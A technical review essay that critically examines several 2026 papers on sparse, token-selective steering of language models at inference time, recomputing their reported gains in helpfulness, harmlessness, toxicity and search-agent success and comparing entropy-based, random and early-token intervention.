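The table doesn't support the paper's claim that sparse steering "strictly dominates" dense steering in quality. By the reward model's scores, correcting every token was slightly better in four of the six rows, and SIA was better by one to two points in the other two, both for Qwen's helpfulness. GPT-4o's judgments favoured SIA in four rows, mostly by small margins. Many of these differences are too small to trust, since the same uncorrected Qwen3-1.7B scored −6.5 on harmlessness in one comparison and −10.3 in another. Skipping the confident tokens seems to lower quality very little, and it may help with ordinary instructions.

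GPT-4o's ratings are a useful check because the reward model that scored the answers and the one that supplied the training rewards both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Hu and colleagues call the two reward models independent, but they could share preferences that the value model learned from the training rewards.

Corrected Qwen models rival their instruction-tuned versions, while corrected Llama models remain far behind theirs on helpfulness. The correction chooses among the base model's ten most likely words, so it can't add an ability the model lacks. Qwen does better partly because its base models already behave somewhat like chatbots. When asked for tools to hack a company, the 4B base model refused and introduced itself as a language model "programmed by OpenAI". Llama's base models often repeated themselves or wrote the user's side of the conversation.

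Hu and colleagues also tried choosing tokens at random and by how far back the model's attention reached, and both did worse than choosing by entropy. Correcting only the beginning of the answer worked about as well as entropy for harmlessness when few tokens were corrected, but worse for helpfulness. High-entropy tokens cluster early in answers to harmful requests and are spread more evenly in other answers, which would explain the difference.

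### Drift and running time

The paper tracks drift using the average entropy of the output. Moderate correction lowered the entropy towards the level of the instruction-tuned model, but correcting too many tokens or too strongly made it rise again. Entropy is an indirect measure of drift because it doesn't show which tokens gained probability. For example, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over the same two tokens have equal entropy, yet the KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats.

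The scores at different correction strengths, $\beta$, give better evidence of damage. When Hu and colleagues corrected every token, raising $\beta$ sometimes made Qwen's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. With fewer corrections, the models tolerated a larger $\beta$. Hu and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in the value model. If the candidates are about equally good, they argue, the estimated differences between them are mostly error, and acting on them only disturbs the output. In their proof, the expected disturbance is $\tfrac12\beta^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error.

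But if the errors for different tokens are independent, the disturbance also has a factor of $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0.06 for the confident distribution in the example and 0.66 for the uncertain one. Noise therefore disturbs the output most where the model is uncertain, which is where SIA intervenes. The argument supports skipping tokens whose alternatives are equally good, but entropy doesn't identify those tokens.

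The main comparison for running time is with best-of-N sampling, which writes several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. By the paper's estimate, correcting 20 percent of tokens matches the best of eight answers with a quarter of the computation. The estimate counts ten value-model passes at each corrected token, or two per token on average, against eight passes of the main model. It leaves out the main model's own pass during correction, which raises the count to three passes against eight and reduces the saving to about 2.7 times.

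On one graphics processor, SIA combined with best-of-N reached the same quality as best-of-N alone 5.5 to 18.9 times faster. For Qwen3-4B, the time fell from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds, but memory use rose from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes because the value model must also be loaded. These timings don't isolate the benefit of skipping tokens. Measuring that would require timing SIA against the same correction applied at every token.

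### How sparse is 20 to 80 percent?

In a 256-token answer, the longest the experiments allowed, SIA would correct between 51 and 205 tokens, so at the upper end it would skip only about a fifth of them. The base model in *Nudging* usually had a clear favourite for the next token, so SIA probably also corrects many tokens where the model has one.

The share of corrected tokens is set indirectly, through an entropy threshold, and varies with the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that a threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and objectives. Harmful requests made the models more uncertain and led to more corrections. When a smaller value model guided a larger main model, correcting fewer tokens often gave the best results.

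SIA reweights only ten of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so it looks much sparser when measured by vocabulary entries. But the experiments sample only from the ten most likely tokens even without correction, so changing the other logits would have no effect.

### When the guide is uncertain too

A token that is hard for the main model may also be hard for the model that corrects it. SIA checks only the main model's uncertainty and then relies on the value model's scores.

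Zhu and colleagues measured how certain such a guide is, using the one from MARA, a network of 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a large model proposes. With two options, the guide's entropy can be at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. It was close to this maximum for most tokens, on both ordinary and harmful prompts, which means the guide gave accepting and rejecting nearly equal probability.

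Their method, TUSA, consults the guide only if the score

$$R = \big(\ln 2 - H\big)\,S$$

reaches a threshold. $H$ is the guide's entropy, and $S$ is a measure of how rare the proposed word is, from 0 for words found in nearly every document to 1 for the rarest. If the guide favours rejection at 90 to 10 percent, the first factor is 0.37. For a word with $S = 0.8$ the score is then 0.29, and for a word like "the" with $S = 0.05$ it is 0.02. The threshold is a multiple of the average score over the most recent tokens. If that average is 0.1 and the multiple is 1, the guide can reject the first word but not the second. After a rejection, TUSA tries the main model's next candidate.

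A relative threshold doesn't guarantee that the guide is certain when it intervenes. If its recent scores are 0.001 and 0.003, the threshold is their average, 0.002, so the guide can intervene with a score of 0.003 even though its prediction is practically a guess. The threshold also partly explains why TUSA skips about half of the steps, since many scores in any series fall below their recent average. Rarity is also a doubtful measure of importance, because "not" is very common and can reverse the meaning of an answer.

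The next table compares TUSA with MARA's guidance at every token on three sets of safety prompts. Each figure is wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, averaged over the published results for three Mistral and two Llama models.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 |
| BeaverTails | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 |
| HarmfulQA | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 |

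The paper reports that TUSA improves "safety preference by up to 15.6%", but that figure combines a gain of 36.2 in helpfulness with a loss of 5.5 in harmlessness. Overall preference appears to be roughly the average of the other two measures, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. TUSA's answers were less harmless than MARA's in nine of the 15 comparisons. Skipping an uncertain guide made the models more helpful, but it usually made the Mistral models less harmless. On two sets of ordinary instructions, TUSA's average advantages in overall preference were 4.9 and 5.6 points.

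Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, used ordinary chat models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to guide base models of 8 or 9 billion. They started from the method in *Nudging*, in which the guide chooses the token wherever the base model's top probability is below 0.4. Across nine pairs of models, more frequent intervention was associated with worse results, and the association was significant on three of six benchmarks. They suspect a vicious circle in which a bad suggestion leads the base model into text that is hard to continue, which triggers further interventions.

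The correlation doesn't prove this, because much of it may come from the guide's model family. The Qwen guide, which was in three of the nine pairs, intervened often and gave poor results. Refusing all guidance once interventions reached 15 percent made results worse, and in one pair accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54 to 46 percent. So the interventions helped on balance, even in pairs that had many of them.

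Their alternative, BlendIn, mixes the two distributions at uncertain tokens and takes the likeliest token of the mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_{\text{guide}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\hat p_{\text{guide}}}{\hat p_{\text{guide}} + \hat p_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is each model's top probability. A bonus of at most 0.1 increases the guide's weight if the guide's suggestion is also plausible under the base model.

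Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25, while an uncertain guide gives them 0.38, 0.20 and 0.42. *Nudging* would choose C, the guide's top token. BlendIn would give the guide a weight of 0.54, which makes the mixed probabilities 0.38, 0.27 and 0.34, so it would choose A. If the guide gave C a probability of 0.90 and split the rest evenly, its weight would be 0.72, and BlendIn would choose C, whose mixed probability would also be 0.72.

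The headline improvement of "up to 50%" comes from 100 test prompts, on which one pair's accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.15. Gan and colleagues also compared three pairs on the full test sets of three benchmarks. Six of the nine results didn't change, and the other three rose by one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The absolute scores are also hard to reconcile. Llama guided by Qwen scored 0.29 on the full mathematics test in one table and 0.12 in another, apparently with the same settings. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, the same pair scored 0.04 on the 100 prompts and 0.54 on the full set, a gap too large to be explained by random sampling.

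Both papers offer a plausible remedy, but neither directly measures how reliable the guide is at tokens where the main model is uncertain. One could measure this by grouping the guide's decisions by the main model's entropy and counting how many in each group were correct.

### Choosing tokens by coin flip

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, did away with the choice altogether. They steered hidden states and let chance decide which ones:

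$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The direction $v$ combines ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activations differ most between texts with and without the target behaviour. The tests covered making toxic text milder and making neutral text express fear or sadness. To keep the text fluent, the method rescales each steered hidden state to its original length, limits its component along $v$ and penalises repetition.

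In Llama 3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering emotions took more tokens, with about 70 percent giving over 75 percent of the full effect. In Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer also made the text more fluent.

Eshraghi and colleagues used the same strength $\alpha$ throughout these comparisons, the highest that did not damage the text when they steered at every token. If weaker steering at every token would have lowered toxicity almost as much, then steering at half of the tokens with the same $\alpha$ should be enough too. They also found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, which suggests that the total amount of steering matters and that steering more often can partly make up for steering less strongly.

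They also tried steering the first 32 or 64 tokens. In this version, a single coin flip decides whether an answer is steered at all, so at $p = 0.5$ about half of the answers stay unchanged. The published averages include these unchanged answers, which makes early steering look weak. The last two rows of the table correct for this by dividing the total effect by the share of answers steered.

| Gemma-2 2B | Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
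|---|---|---|---|
| Random, $p = 0.1$ | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random, $p = 0.3$ | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random, $p = 0.5$ | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random, $p = 0.9$ | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens | 29% | 0.229 | 0.089 |
| First 64 tokens | 55% | 0.236 | 0.161 |

When 29 percent of tokens were steered, steering those at the beginning reduced toxicity by about a fifth more than steering random ones, and raised fear by about 60 percent more. The margins of error are wide, but the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that early tokens matter for harmlessness. Steering 64 tokens instead of 32 reduced toxicity almost no further, but nearly doubled the gain in fear. A text may need steering only at the start to avoid toxic language, but for longer to sustain an emotion.

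So the choice of tokens seems to matter, although toxicity is easy enough to reduce that a poor choice also works. Random choice did worse than entropy in SIA, but this conflicts less with the steering result because SIA and steering affect later text differently. SIA can affect it only through the token it selects, and at a random position one token is often so probable that the selection doesn't change. A steered hidden state affects later tokens, including unsteered ones, even if the current word stays the same, because attention in the following layers uses it at every later step.

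Eshraghi and colleagues didn't compare their method with SIA, on the grounds that SIA needs a trained value model and that the two use different measures of success. But the entropy test needs no second model, so they could have used it to decide where to add the same vector, at the same share of tokens, and compared the result with choosing tokens at random. They recommend random choice as a control for any method that claims to select the right tokens, and that control would have been useful in the TUSA experiments.

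### Changing a few vocabulary entries

SIA reweights the main model's ten most likely tokens. *RIVO* (Li, Huang and Yu, 2026) uses a small network to select which logits to change. It is designed for research agents, which are language models that search for documents over many rounds before answering a question. These agents can get stuck on an unproductive line of search, and RIVO is meant to redirect them.

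After each search, RIVO estimates the agent's confidence in its current answer and how much attention it pays to the new documents. It redirects the agent if confidence is low, the attention pattern hasn't settled and the new documents receive less attention than the previous ones. A 0.6-billion-parameter network, trained on about 26,000 labelled steps, can also trigger a redirection when these conditions aren't met.

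The same small network then corrects the logits while the agent writes a hint about where to search next. At each token of the hint, it turns its hidden state $h$ into a correction for the whole vocabulary, of which only the $K$ entries with the largest absolute values remain:

$$\Delta z = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad z' = z + \beta\,(M \odot \Delta z).$$

Using the product of two thin matrices keeps the number of trained weights small, and the mask $M$ selects the $K$ entries. Finally, the agent rewrites the hint as a search query, without any change to its own weights.

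Suppose four tokens have logits of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0, and the proposed correction is 2, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With $K = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the new logits are 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first token's probability rises from 0.21 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 under the full correction. The mask leaves the third and fourth logits unchanged, but their probabilities fall by the same factor, from 0.13 and 0.08 to 0.07 and 0.04, because all four probabilities must add up to 1.

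Ranking by the size of the correction can fill some of the $K$ places with tokens that will hardly ever appear in the text, even after correction. For example, adding 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million raises that probability to only about 55 in a million. Weighting each proposed change by the token's current probability would avoid this, but could miss an unlikely word that the agent needs.

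RIVO beat strong competing methods by up to 4.36 points. On BrowseCore, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for these experiments, the success rate fell by 2.48 points without the logit correction and by 5.67 points without the network that helps decide when to redirect. The correction is therefore useful, but the timing of the intervention seems to matter more. These results don't test the mask, which would require comparing different values of $K$ with an unmasked correction.

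The paper also proves that a sufficiently small correction improves the expected result if it shifts probability towards more useful search directions. The proof assumes this shift, so the experiments have to show whether training produces such a correction.

### Words and what they have in common

A token's logit is $z_v = h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation and $w_v$ is the token's vector in the output matrix. Changing selected logits works well for targeting a particular word but less well for a topic, because related words have separate logits.

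Lowering $z_v$ for one token doesn't change the logits of its synonyms, plural or translations. Their probabilities rise, because the probability lost by the first token is shared among all the others.

The alternative is to edit $h$ just before the output layer. Subtracting a multiple $c$ of some direction $d$ changes the logit of each token $v$ by $-c\,(d \cdot w_v)$, so all tokens whose vectors point along $d$ become less likely. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to find such directions by training a sparse autoencoder on the output matrix, so that each token's vector becomes a combination of features it shares with other tokens. In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit of "bug" was 20.4 higher than that of "insect" after a sentence about a programmer who had reproduced a crash, and features related to software defects contributed most to the difference.

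An invented example shows how the two kinds of edit differ. Suppose "bug", "defect" and "report" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their vectors' dot products with a "software defect" direction are 2, 1.8 and 0.1. The strengths below give both edits a KL divergence of about 0.95 nats.

| | "bug" | "defect" | "report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logit of "bug" lowered by 3 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
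| Direction subtracted with $c = 1.6$ | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Lowering the listed word more than doubles the probability of its near-synonym, while the other edit suppresses both words. Such a comparison needs matched KL divergence, because otherwise the edit that suppresses more words might just be stronger.

A word list also can't separate the meanings of a word. "Bug" has a single vector for insects and software errors, so lowering its logit affects both. Removing only the part of $h$ along the software direction has a large effect where that part is large, which should mainly be in text about software. Using eight features per meaning, He and colleagues identified the intended sense of ambiguous words in 80 to 92 percent of new contexts in three models, compared with 41 to 42 percent when they shuffled the training labels.

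The features describe the output matrix imperfectly. In six models, they reproduced 72 to 81 percent of the tested logit differences with the right sign and an error below half. When He and colleagues replaced the output matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same in only 33 percent of cases. An edit to $h$ avoids this error because the original matrix still computes the logits. But a list of a feature's strongest words may leave out others that the edit changes, so side effects have to be measured on the actual output. Like other feature steering, the edit is dense in the hidden state, and it changes nearly every logit.
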